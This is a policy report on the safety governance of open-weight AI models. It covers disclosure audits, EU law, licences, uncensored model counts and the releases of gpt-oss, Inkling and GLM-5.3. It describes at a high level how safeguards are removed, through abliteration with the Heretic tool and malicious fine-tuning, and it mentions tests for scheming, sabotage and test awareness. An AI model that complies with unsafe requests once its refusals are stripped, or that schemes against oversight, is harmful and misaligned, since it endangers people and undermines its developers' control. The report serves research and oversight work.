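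The average score was 41 out of 100, down 17 points from 2024. Stricter scoring may explain part of the drop, because the researchers changed the indicators and set higher standards for several of them. But companies also became less willing to take part. Only 30 per cent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent a year earlier.

The five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, both overall and in every broad area. Some of this advantage is automatic, since anyone who downloads a model can see its size and architecture. Six companies, including Google, Mistral and OpenAI, earned no points for this kind of basic information. IBM's score of 95 also raised the open-weight average considerably. If IBM had scored 41, that average would have been about 11 points lower.

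DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. Meta, also in the bottom half, fell 29 points in a year. Stanford University (2025) links such changes in score to changes in practice, and notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

The index scores one leading model per company, so it is a poor guide to some open-weight releases. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists closed models for Google (Gemini 2.5), Mistral (Mistral Medium 3) and OpenAI (o3). OpenAI's score therefore leaves out gpt-oss, for which the company published the only tampering evaluation in Casper's audit.

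### Has reporting improved since?

Later audits covered different questions, so they can't show a clear trend. Chae and colleagues examined the model cards of the 500 models with the most downloads on 11 January 2026. Of these models, 498 had a card, 376 had fields specifically about safety, and only 106 referred to an acceptable-use policy.

Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords to see which risks they covered, and counted 256 models under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. But their keywords for this category include every word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that advertised a model's coding capabilities would count. The number of cards that discuss weapons is probably much lower. The researchers also found that safety sections often contain only general warnings, for example that a model may produce harmful content, with no account of what the developer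 tested or when the safeguards failed.

A model's popularity was almost unrelated to the number of these keywords in its card. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many, and cards for Qwen models few. Users evidently download poorly documented models as readily as well-documented ones, which gives developers little reason to write more.

Auditors who read only the cards can miss information that developers disclose elsewhere. *ES-Trace* (2026) checked 26 code-writing models for 20 kinds of information about ethical sourcing, such as emissions from training. The cards alone lacked 55 per cent of the information, and 34 per cent was still missing after technical papers and other documents were added. Safety information may also be spread across documents, in which case Chae's figures understate what developers disclose. Even an audit that included technical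 reports would miss the post on X that Tse and colleagues cite as their source for Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3.

Most model families fell short on every criterion in the review by Paskov and colleagues, which is the closest thing to an update of Casper's audit. Some developers, such as the Apertus team, have done more, but there is no good evidence yet that this has become common.

### What European law requires

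The EU's AI Act sets minimum legal disclosure requirements for anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe, including companies based elsewhere. Open-licence models are exempt from some of these requirements, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

| Duty | Most models | Open-licence models | Open-licence models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
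| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the European Commission and manage systemic risks | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must not only use a free licence but also provide the model free of charge and publish its weights, architecture and information on how to use it, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Chae and colleagues note that a model card can often provide the required architecture and usage information. The exemption therefore gives developers a reason to publish a model card, but not to include safety results in it.

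The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the earlier estimates, Inkling's pretraining (1.1 × 10²⁵) is just over the line and GLM-5's (6.8 × 10²⁴) is under it. Later training would have to add the equivalent of about 13 trillion tokens to bring GLM-5.3 over. Two of the strongest open-weight models could therefore face very different duties because of a modest difference in computing, whatever each can do after tampering. (Companies that modify a model rarely do enough training to take on these duties themselves.)

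California's law covers even fewer open-weight developers. Chae and colleagues report that it applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about nine times the number used to train Inkling.

Developers can comply with the EU rules by following the Code of Practice or by other adequate means. The code's transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which covers training data, capabilities, limitations and intended uses. The form is the closest thing to an official template, but the Act requires developers to share such documentation only with authorities and companies that build on the model. The only document every developer must publish is a summary of training content, which isn't a safety report.

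The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It enforces the duties through its AI Office, which sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects developers to have their documentation ready, and that it asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions.

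Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. One set of requests concerned safety, and the other concerned copyright and transparency. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the second set was aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a training summary.

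The AI Office also has new channels for complaints, including one for companies that receive inadequate documentation from a model's developer. This could help because these companies are likely to be the first to notice what is missing. But the office is small for the job. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the new enforcement team has 38 people, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

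According to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the EU's AI Office can order a developer to take a model off the European market. Such an order can't recall copies already downloaded, so requiring documents before release would do more good, but the EU exempts open-licence models below the systemic-risk threshold from that duty.

### Why developers disclose so little

Limited resources explain some of the missing disclosures. A developer has to run a tampering evaluation before it can report one, and small developers may lack the staff. But writing up a completed test takes little work compared with training a model, and IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the index and stay in business.

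Rivalry is probably a stronger reason. Competitors can use a detailed account of the training data to build a similar model. The dispute over distillation may make developers especially reluctant to list the models whose outputs they trained on.

Legal risk also discourages disclosure. A list of training data sources can help copyright owners bring a claim, and a published test showing that a model became dangerous after tampering could be used against the developer if someone later misused the model. A developer that never ran the test has no such result to hand over, so rules that punish bad results more than missing ones would discourage testing. Casper and colleagues add that some major open-weight developers don't consistently protect outside researchers from legal action over good-faith safety tests, which makes it harder for others to supply the missing results.

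The lack of an agreed template makes reports difficult to compare, but a template alone would not fix the problem. Hugging Face's cards already have a standard field for carbon emissions, but developers did not have to fill it in. *ES-Trace* found it missing from all 26 cards, even though some developers had published emissions data in their technical papers.

Customers may be able to get developers to disclose more. In the Transparency Index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest on data, labour and computing. IBM's very high score may account for some of this gap, and companies that sell to businesses may be more open for other reasons. Still, business customers can ask questions before they sign a contract, which gives them leverage that people who download a free model don't have.

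### What a minimal template would contain

Chae and colleagues propose a full safety card for open-weight models. It covers the model's origins, how the developer trained it to behave safely, how it responds to various kinds of misuse, its known failures, and advice for people who modify it. They give the most weight to origins and make benchmark results optional, arguing that a model's safety can't be understood without knowing which other models shaped it.

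That emphasis is useful to a company that is choosing a model to build on and needs to know what flaws it might inherit, but less useful for judging whether a release was safe. The card covers how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards, but not what dangerous tasks the model can do afterwards. It has no entry for staged release or for how much hazardous text the developer removed. It is also several pages long, and Chae and colleagues acknowledge that long disclosure forms can crowd out more useful information.

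A shorter form could cover the gaps that the audits found.

| Item | What the developer would report | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Size and training | Active parameters, training tokens and computing used in later training | Partly, since the weights reveal the parameters |
| Origins | The base model, and any models whose outputs it trained on | Partly, since statistical tests can often identify a base model |
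| Data filtering | Subjects covered, share of text removed, stage of training and computing used | Only indirectly, by testing what the model knows |
| Tampering evaluation | Methods, effort, and the highest scores on dangerous tasks before and after | Yes, by repeating the tests |
| Comparison | The models used as a baseline, and their dates | Yes, if those models are open |
| Release | Who had access before publication, for how long, and what changed as a result | Only by asking the testers |

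The form could also include the disclosure about internal reasoning that Tse and colleagues call for, and note any risks the monitoring misses.

The form should require an answer to every item, even if the answer is "not done". Casper and colleagues could not tell whether a developer hadn't used a safeguard or just hadn't mentioned it, and this rule would remove most of that doubt. It would also make bad test results harder to hide, because a developer would have to lie about them instead of leaving them out. Developers wouldn't have to publish working instructions for an attack, since the type of method, the effort involved and the scores are enough for comparison.

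Developers would still be assessing themselves. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits and checks by hosting platforms, and open weights make some of these checks easy. Data filtering is the hardest item to verify. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that could prove a developer had left certain material out of the training data, but these methods require far too much computing for a large model.

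Hosting platforms are in the best position to get developers to fill in the form, because they already control the header of every model card. A platform that refused incomplete uploads might lose developers to a competitor, so Hugging Face and ModelScope would do better to introduce such a rule together. Chae and colleagues suggest a milder approach, giving well-documented models a badge or a higher search ranking. One platform could try that alone, and developers who want downloads would have a reason to complete the form.

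## What happens to safety terms after release

Even a thorough model card describes only the version of the model that its developer uploaded. Anyone can alter the weights and upload the result with a different card and licence, or with neither. Whether safety terms last therefore depends on the people who alter the model, who never agreed to those terms, and on the platforms that host the altered versions.

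### Licences that restrict use

A use-restricting licence lets people download, change and share a model but forbids certain uses, such as surveillance or writing malware. The best-known family, Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), dates from a 2018 proposal. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023. The repositories included those for the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Meta's Llama 2 also had use restrictions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models without such restrictions were losing download share, mainly to models with acceptable-use policies.

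Joining a convention based on a shared licence takes almost no effort, because a developer only has to attach the licence. McDuff and colleagues want to standardise the terms so that users don't have to work out how each licence differs, while allowing different terms for special cases such as medicine.

Enforcement is much harder, and it falls mainly to the developer, which granted the licence. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), an early proposal for these licences, warned that lawsuits take time and money, and suggested that a company offering AI as a service could instead cut off a customer who broke the terms. A developer of open weights can't do this. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) argues that developers need better tools for finding out whether users comply.

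Some breaches are public. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) identified 52 web applications, mostly for erotic role-play, that ran on 98 open models without safeguards. The licences of 25 of these models ruled out commercial use, but 25 of the applications used them commercially anyway. The paper does not mention any developer taking action, and it is unclear whether any developer has ever sued over a use restriction. These breaches should be the easiest to pursue because the applications are publicly advertised, unlike malware that someone writes at home.

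### How quickly restrictions disappear

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how long use restrictions stay visible as people build on a model. They collected the records of all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They used tags, model cards and repository names to work out about a million links between parent models and derivatives.

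A program then searched each licence for prohibitions near words for harms such as surveillance or malware. In a check against 200 licences, 96 per cent of those it flagged did restrict use, and it found 91 per cent of the restrictive ones. Xu and colleagues traced the 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models that had use restrictions, through up to ten successive alterations such as fine-tuning, merging or compression.

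Visible restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 steps. On the fitted curve, the share of descendants that still show a restriction after h steps is

0.5^(h/1.31),

which gives 59 per cent after one step, 35 per cent after two and 20 per cent after three. If one person fine-tunes a restricted model, another merges the result with something else and a third compresses it, the chance that the final version still shows a restriction is about one in five.

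Xu and colleagues also found that public records were complete enough to determine which terms applied for only 38 per cent of direct derivatives. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps of derivation, then fell to 26 per cent at the sixth and 9 per cent at the seventh. The paper calls the seventh step the "governance horizon" because, from that step on, at least 80 per cent of descendants lack sufficient evidence.

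Disclosure is less durable than that headline suggests, since the records already fail for 62 per cent of direct derivatives. The first alteration also matters most in practice. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, only 7 per cent of downloads go to models that people have altered two or more times.

Most of the loss of safety terms comes from missing information, and deliberate relicensing seems to play a smaller part. When people merged a restricted model with an unrestricted one, they gave the result a permissive licence 6.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent when all the parent models had restrictions. Differences in the models' ages may explain some of that gap.

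Ordinary software usually comes with better records of what it was built from than AI models do. A software package has to list the other packages it needs, or it won't install properly, whereas a fine-tuned model runs just as well if its uploader never names the parent model. Xu and colleagues traced restrictive licences through Python software packages and found that average restrictiveness fell by about half in the first step, then levelled off. The comparison with models is rough, because software licences contain a different kind of restriction and the researchers scored them differently.

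Hosting platforms could fill in some of the missing terms. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which a model with no stated licence takes on the terms of its ancestors. The horizon did not move when the platform applied the rule to fewer than half of these models, and many had no ancestor with stated terms to copy. A rule that every model must have a declared licence, with a restrictive one as the default, worked better. It moved the horizon to 8.5 steps on average when enforced for half of the models with missing terms, and to about 20 when enforced for three quarters. Part of this gain comes from how the simulation defines success, since it counts a model as settled once it has the default licence, even if that licence doesn't match its ancestors' actual terms.

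A restriction can still be legally binding after the notice disappears. But a company that wants to comply can't follow terms it never sees.

### Counting models without safeguards

Many uploaders remove a model's refusals and advertise the result as "uncensored". One popular method, abliteration, needs no further training. It finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusals, then edits the weights so the model can no longer produce that pattern. A free tool called Heretic, released in late 2025, automates the process. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, says the tool needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes.

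10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) shows Heretic's effect on the supply of uncensored models. People uploaded about 89 newly uncensored models a month to Hugging Face in the 22 months before Heretic, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

Estimates of the total depend on the method. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched names, tags and model cards for telltale words. Lin and colleagues started from known uncensored models and datasets and used machine learning to find others connected to them. 10a Labs combined keyword searches with lists of prolific uploaders and used an AI model to sort the results.

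| Count by | Period or date | Models on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To March 2025 | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | To 9 September 2025 | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies |
| WYSU | May 2026 | More than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024 |

Each count has errors. Sokhansanj's search words included "roleplay", which can describe a model with its refusals intact. Lin's total includes models that never had safeguards to remove, such as the original Mistral-7B. 10a Labs did not check its AI model's classifications against human judgement. About three quarters of the uploads in Lin's total, and 70 per cent of the originals and copies counted by 10a Labs, are compressed versions of models that were already available rather than new models.

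Sokhansanj tried 50 unsafe prompts on 20 of the altered models and found that they complied 80 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent for unmodified models. The test measured compliance, and a model that complies can still give useless advice. Many of the uploaded models are also probably too small to pose the most serious risks, since 10a Labs found that 41 per cent had between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

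Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of the 8,608 models by September 2025, with figures missing for 837 of them. One ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Lin's average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a much larger total of about 179 million, but ten models, led by Mistral-7B, account for nearly half of it.

These download counts don't measure how many people use the models, and they leave out copies downloaded from other sites. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a scan that found 175,000 publicly reachable computers running open models, most of them ordinary ones. A single download to one of these machines could serve many people.

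Downloads don't show what people use the models for either, and the applications people build are only a rough guide. 10a Labs classified 25 per cent of 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read 229 such applications and judged only 14 (6 per cent) malicious, all of them for erotic role-play or stories. The share of malicious applications may have risen by 2026, but the difference could also come from the AI model that 10a Labs used to classify them. Experts told NPR that security researchers and police have legitimate uses for models that don't refuse requests.

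### What hosting platforms can still do

Once the weights are public, hosting platforms are the main remaining point of control. Lin and colleagues say that uploading uncensored models breaches Hugging Face's content policy, but that the company acts only when users report a model. Hugging Face had put warning labels on 16.5 per cent of the models they found. The site still lists thousands of models under the word "abliterated", so the company either interprets its policy more narrowly than Lin and colleagues do or rarely enforces it. Casper and colleagues say that platforms struggle to reliably identify and remove offending models among so many uploads.

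Developers can also gate a model, so that users must log in and get permission before downloading it. But Sokhansanj points out that people who upload their own copies don't have to keep the gate.

Deleting an original model does little once others have repackaged it. One uploader, huihui-ai, published 192 uncensored models, and other accounts turned them into about 1,800 compressed copies. Repackaging is much more concentrated than production, and three accounts made 52 per cent of the copies 10a Labs counted. A platform could therefore reach many copies by dealing with a few accounts. One of the three, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, though 10a Labs reports that versions of the models persist elsewhere. Compressing a model takes little skill, so new accounts could take over the work.

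Uploaders can also move to another site. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they studied on at least one of five other platforms, including 1,670 on ModelScope. The ModelScope figure is surprising because Sokhansanj describes access to uncensored models there as regulated by the Chinese government. After Lin and colleagues reported their findings, two smaller platforms, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised improvements. Heretic's developer told NPR that he was preparing to keep his tool available if platforms began removing abliterated models. He objects to a few large companies deciding what AI may say.

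Platforms have more influence over casual users. Many people install models through Ollama, a program that downloads them from its own catalogue with a single command. 10a Labs found references to Ollama in 43 per cent of the applications it studied, and to direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14 per cent. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, months before Heretic increased the supply of models, which suggests that convenience matters more than supply. If so, removing uncensored models from the catalogues that are easiest to use would probably prevent more misuse than deleting obscure originals.

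Platforms would have to agree that uncensored models should be removed before taking them down, and some businesses depend on these models. Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model, and hobbyists then made 73 repackaged copies of that version.

### Child safety: wide agreement, limited effect

In April 2024, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Stability AI and the model-sharing site Civitai were among the companies that committed to child-safety principles drawn up by the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. They promised to keep child sexual abuse material out of training data, test before release whether models can produce it, and maintain protections after release.

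Researchers at Stanford found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. LAION published a cleaned version of the dataset in August 2024, and at about the same time the company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Other people had already saved the model, and copies remained on Hugging Face.

The harm continued after the pledge. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published a year and a half later, found that altered open image generators are the most common tools for making this material. Image generators are usually much smaller than leading language models, so people can easily run and alter them at home. The older ones were public before anyone signed, and some newer ones come from companies, such as Alibaba, that were not among the original signatories.

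In Lin's tests, uncensored language models complied with 66 per cent of requests related to child abuse, compared with 21 per cent for models that still had safeguards. If the norm against helping with child abuse, which almost no one opposes, has had this little effect on existing models, developers should expect less from agreements on contested questions, such as how much help a model may give with hacking.

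### Tracing a derivative to its parent

Platforms could restore missing terms, or warn users about a flawed parent model, if they could tell which model each upload was derived from. Developers can help by adding a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies a model or its output. In an open-weight model, the watermark has to be part of the weights, because users can switch off anything added during text generation.

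Ordinary changes to a model can destroy its watermark. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested watermarks against compression, the removal of some weights, merging and fine-tuning, which people routinely do for harmless reasons. Casper and colleagues conclude from this kind of evidence that common changes can make current watermarks undetectable. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) introduced the first watermark designed specifically to survive merging, and tested it through several rounds of merging with three methods. A watermark also requires the developer's cooperation, and can't be added to copies already downloaded.

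Heritage inference, which tests whether one model derives from another, doesn't need the developers' cooperation. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, while a derivative keeps traces of its parent's. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents tests that calculate how likely the similarity between two models would be if they had been trained independently. The basic tests still work after long fine-tuning but fail if someone deliberately disguises the weights. A further test works despite some disguises and can identify a parent even after individual layers have been retrained from scratch.

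*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a faster test that recognised fine-tuned, compressed and trimmed derivatives. The test cannot show which of two related models came first, though upload dates will often settle that. It also does not link a model to another whose answers were used to train it, because distillation copies behaviour but not weights. *LLM DNA* (2025) describes a method that compares behaviour instead, and that grouped two models whose connection Hugging Face did not document. However, similar behaviour can also come from similar training data, so it is weaker evidence that a licence applies.

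The number of tests is a problem on a large platform. Comparing every pair of models in Xu's snapshot would take about 2.3 trillion tests. But a platform could compare each upload with only the most important parents. With 100 such parents and 5,000 uploads a day, it would need 500,000 tests a day, and Casper and colleagues say a single test takes little computation. Merged models would remain difficult, since existing methods mostly assume one parent.

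Knowing a model's parent does not show how people use the model. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe the obstacles to observing AI in use in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which draws on three workshops and a review of research. NIST, which published the report, explains that tests before release can't replace monitoring because AI systems behave variably and sometimes unpredictably in use. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can monitor it, but has no duty to tell the developer what it sees. Chae and colleagues accept that better documentation alone cannot remove these risks, and call for technical ways to detect misuse, backed by enforcement and law.

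## Three releases compared: gpt-oss, Inkling and GLM-5.3

An emerging convention would probably show most clearly in what developers do just before release. OpenAI followed one possible routine in August 2025. It removed the safeguards from a private copy of its open-weight model gpt-oss, measured what the copy could do, compared the results with existing models, and then published the weights. Thinking Machines did much the same with Inkling in July 2026. A month later, Z.ai took a different approach to releasing GLM-5.3, which was better at hacking than any earlier open model.

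### gpt-oss: a developer attacks its own model

OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss in July 2025, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it for more safety tests, and the weights came out on 5 August. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's main study of what an attacker could do with the weights. Wallace and colleagues altered the model as a determined attacker might, which they called malicious fine-tuning, rather than only counting its refusals.

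OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing who still couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The attack had two parts. One used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to almost zero while largely preserving its general ability. The other aimed to make the model as capable as possible in biology or hacking through further training. The researchers left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the level that would worry the company and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

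For biology, the team trained the model to search the web while it worked and gave it a large mixture of biology questions. Its weakest skill was finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team used another OpenAI model, o3, to insert errors into published procedures for it to practise on. The altered model still did worse than human experts at this. But on a test of written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The released model scored zero on that test because it refused every question, so testing it alone would have shown almost nothing about what it knew.

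Wallace and colleagues then compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for biological weapons, and with three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It generally scored higher than all three open-weight models, though often by very little. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was available.

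The rival models were not fine-tuned or given the same tools as gpt-oss, so they could probably have done better. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which is the safer error for a release decision.

Training for hacking achieved much less. The team trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, but its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, completed an attack without hints. Most of the failures had little to do with security. For example, the model wasted time on slow commands or gave up on promising approaches too early. Retrying could have made up for some of this, but the team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public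 code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web search. The Moonshot and Alibaba models came out too late for SecureBio to include, so the baseline was out of date when the study appeared. METR and others also gave feedback. OpenAI kept the altered weights private, but it outlined its methods, published the scores and listed the study's weaknesses. One weakness is that attackers might gain more by putting back the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data.

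### Inkling: more testers and fewer numbers

Thinking Machines credits OpenAI's study as the framework for its own fine-tuning tests, which is direct evidence that one developer adopted a rival's safety practice. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of tests on Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small.

The internal tests covered weapons and hacking, a broad range of other misuse, and harmful requests involving pictures or sound. The last group, in 17 languages, paired each harmful prompt with a similar-looking harmless one so that a model could not do well just by refusing everything.

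Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could detect that it was being tested. Scale AI tried to make the model break the company's rules, and Handshake AI examined how it responded to vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. Together, these tests covered a wider range of risks than OpenAI's study. Apollo's tests are particularly important because few open-weight developers have reported looking for such behaviour.

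Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned copies of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and hacking tests on them. The copies gave no more help than comparable open models did. The company concluded that releasing the models was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

That conclusion is plausible for a model that wasn't the strongest available, but Thinking Machines' fine-tuning test was easier to pass than OpenAI's. OpenAI removed the refusals and then trained the model further in the dangerous subjects. Thinking Machines describes only the first step. The second step is more worrying for Inkling because the company promotes the model as a base for customers to fine-tune.

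The outside testers also applied a modest standard. They checked whether the model added risk compared with existing open models or, where relevant, had meaningfully weaker safeguards than other open models. Some open models have very weak safeguards, as CAISI's tests of DeepSeek showed. Thinking Machines doesn't name the comparison models or publish any scores in its account, so nobody can check how close the results were.

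The documents released with the weights contained even less. In *Inkling*, Willison called the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies, and he found almost nothing of interest in the separate document on training data. The longer account appeared only after the weights of both models were public, so people who downloaded Inkling on the first day had to trust that the company had tested it.

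### Thinking Machines' plan for stronger models

Thinking Machines does not expect to justify every future release in the same way. As its models approach the frontier, it proposes to widen access in stages, with each stage depending on what the company learned from the previous one.

| Stage | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A limited group uses the model through a service | Defenders find weaknesses and repair them |
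| Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the company's computers | They build tools that detect or block attacks |
| Vetted researchers examine its internal workings | They learn how its safeguards fail |
| The public uses a monitored service | The company sees how people try to misuse it |
| Anyone can download the weights | Full openness, if the evidence supports it |

Thinking Machines stresses that a model need not reach the last stage. It already sells the hosted fine-tuning stage as Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend it. Still, hosted fine-tuning would give customers much of what they want from open weights while letting the company correct its mistakes.

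Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what should stop the process, but it promises a more detailed framework. Inkling did not go through all these stages. The company gave outside testers early access and then published the weights. When Willison wrote on 16 July, the company was still testing Inkling-Small and had promised to publish its weights once testing was complete.

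### GLM-5.3: two weeks between announcement and release

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and warned that it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the weights would have to wait. Access initially ran through Z.ai's own systems. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company let only selected security partners use the model, in controlled environments, while it tested and strengthened its protections for two weeks. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. (Concordia later wrote its framework for open-weight models with Z.ai.)

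Z.ai's own scores show why it hesitated. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws, and the other two tests measure how far it can turn flaws into working attacks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 (open) | Claude Fable 5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, score | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench, score | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours | 29 | 105 | 36 | 181 |
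| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 solved 15 per cent of ExploitGym's 869 tasks in six hours, and its predecessor solved less than 5 per cent. Z.ai adjusted the time limits to each model's speed, which favours fast models. At the speeds Z.ai used, GLM-5.3 could write about as much in two hours as Kimi K3 could in six. GLM-5.3 still solved 105 tasks in two hours, while Kimi K3 solved 70 in six, so speed accounts for only part of GLM-5.3's lead.

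The case for releasing GLM-5.3 depends heavily on which capability is considered. A version of DeepSeek V4 Pro from the same month scored 83.3 on CyberGym, so GLM-5.3 added little to open models' ability to find flaws, but it added a great deal to their ability to exploit them. Neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines had faced this problem, because both found that their models were close in capability to those people could already download.

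*GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's model card, calls the new hacking ability "emergent" and reports that it developed faster than expected. Axios reports that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true if practice at finding flaws also made the model unexpectedly good at exploiting them. Thinking Machines suspects that some dangerous abilities appear only when developers train for them, and criticises researchers who celebrate high hacking scores as milestones. If Thinking Machines is right, a convention could also cover the decision to train a model on hacking tasks, which comes well before the decision to publish it. Developers who want better tools for defence would have a strong reason to object.

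GLM-5.3 also shows how much a worst-case study can miss, since such a study shows only that an attacker could do at least as well as the testers did. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found that extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but they acknowledge that their training set was small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploitation scores through later training alone. If Z.ai had tested GLM-5.2 in June with a few hundred practice challenges, it might have concluded that nobody could make the model much more dangerous, and its own work would have disproved this two months later.

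### What the two weeks changed

Z.ai announced the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August. IT Home's *GLM-5.3* reports that this followed two extra weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation. An Italian account, noze's *GLM-5.3*, reports that the files appeared on 25 August, three days before the company's deadline.

Because Z.ai set the length of the delay in advance, the delay seems to have been meant more for strengthening protections than for deciding whether to release. The company could have extended it if the tests had gone badly, but it did not say publicly what result would have made it do so. The model card describes how Z.ai ran its benchmarks, including the time limits and the websites the model could reach, but doesn't mention the two-week review or any safety test.

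At the launch, Z.ai had described three layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the third. Spending two weeks on the first two would have made Z.ai's own service safer, but not the copies on other people's computers.

The GLM-5.3 licence is meant to extend some control to other companies' services. Users may run and fine-tune the model and sell products based on it, but an organisation with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must go through a security review before offering it to others as a hosted service. The other terms are close to those of the permissive MIT licence. The review clause could prompt a very large cloud company to add its own filters before millions of customers reach the model. However, companies of that size are the most likely to have security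 teams already, while a small host with no checks on its customers needs no review. The clause also covers the companies best able to undercut Z.ai's own service, so it may have a commercial purpose.

### Assessments from outside

The main public assessments came after the weights were released. On 17 September, 20 days after the release, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The Institute's finding agrees with Z.ai's own scores.

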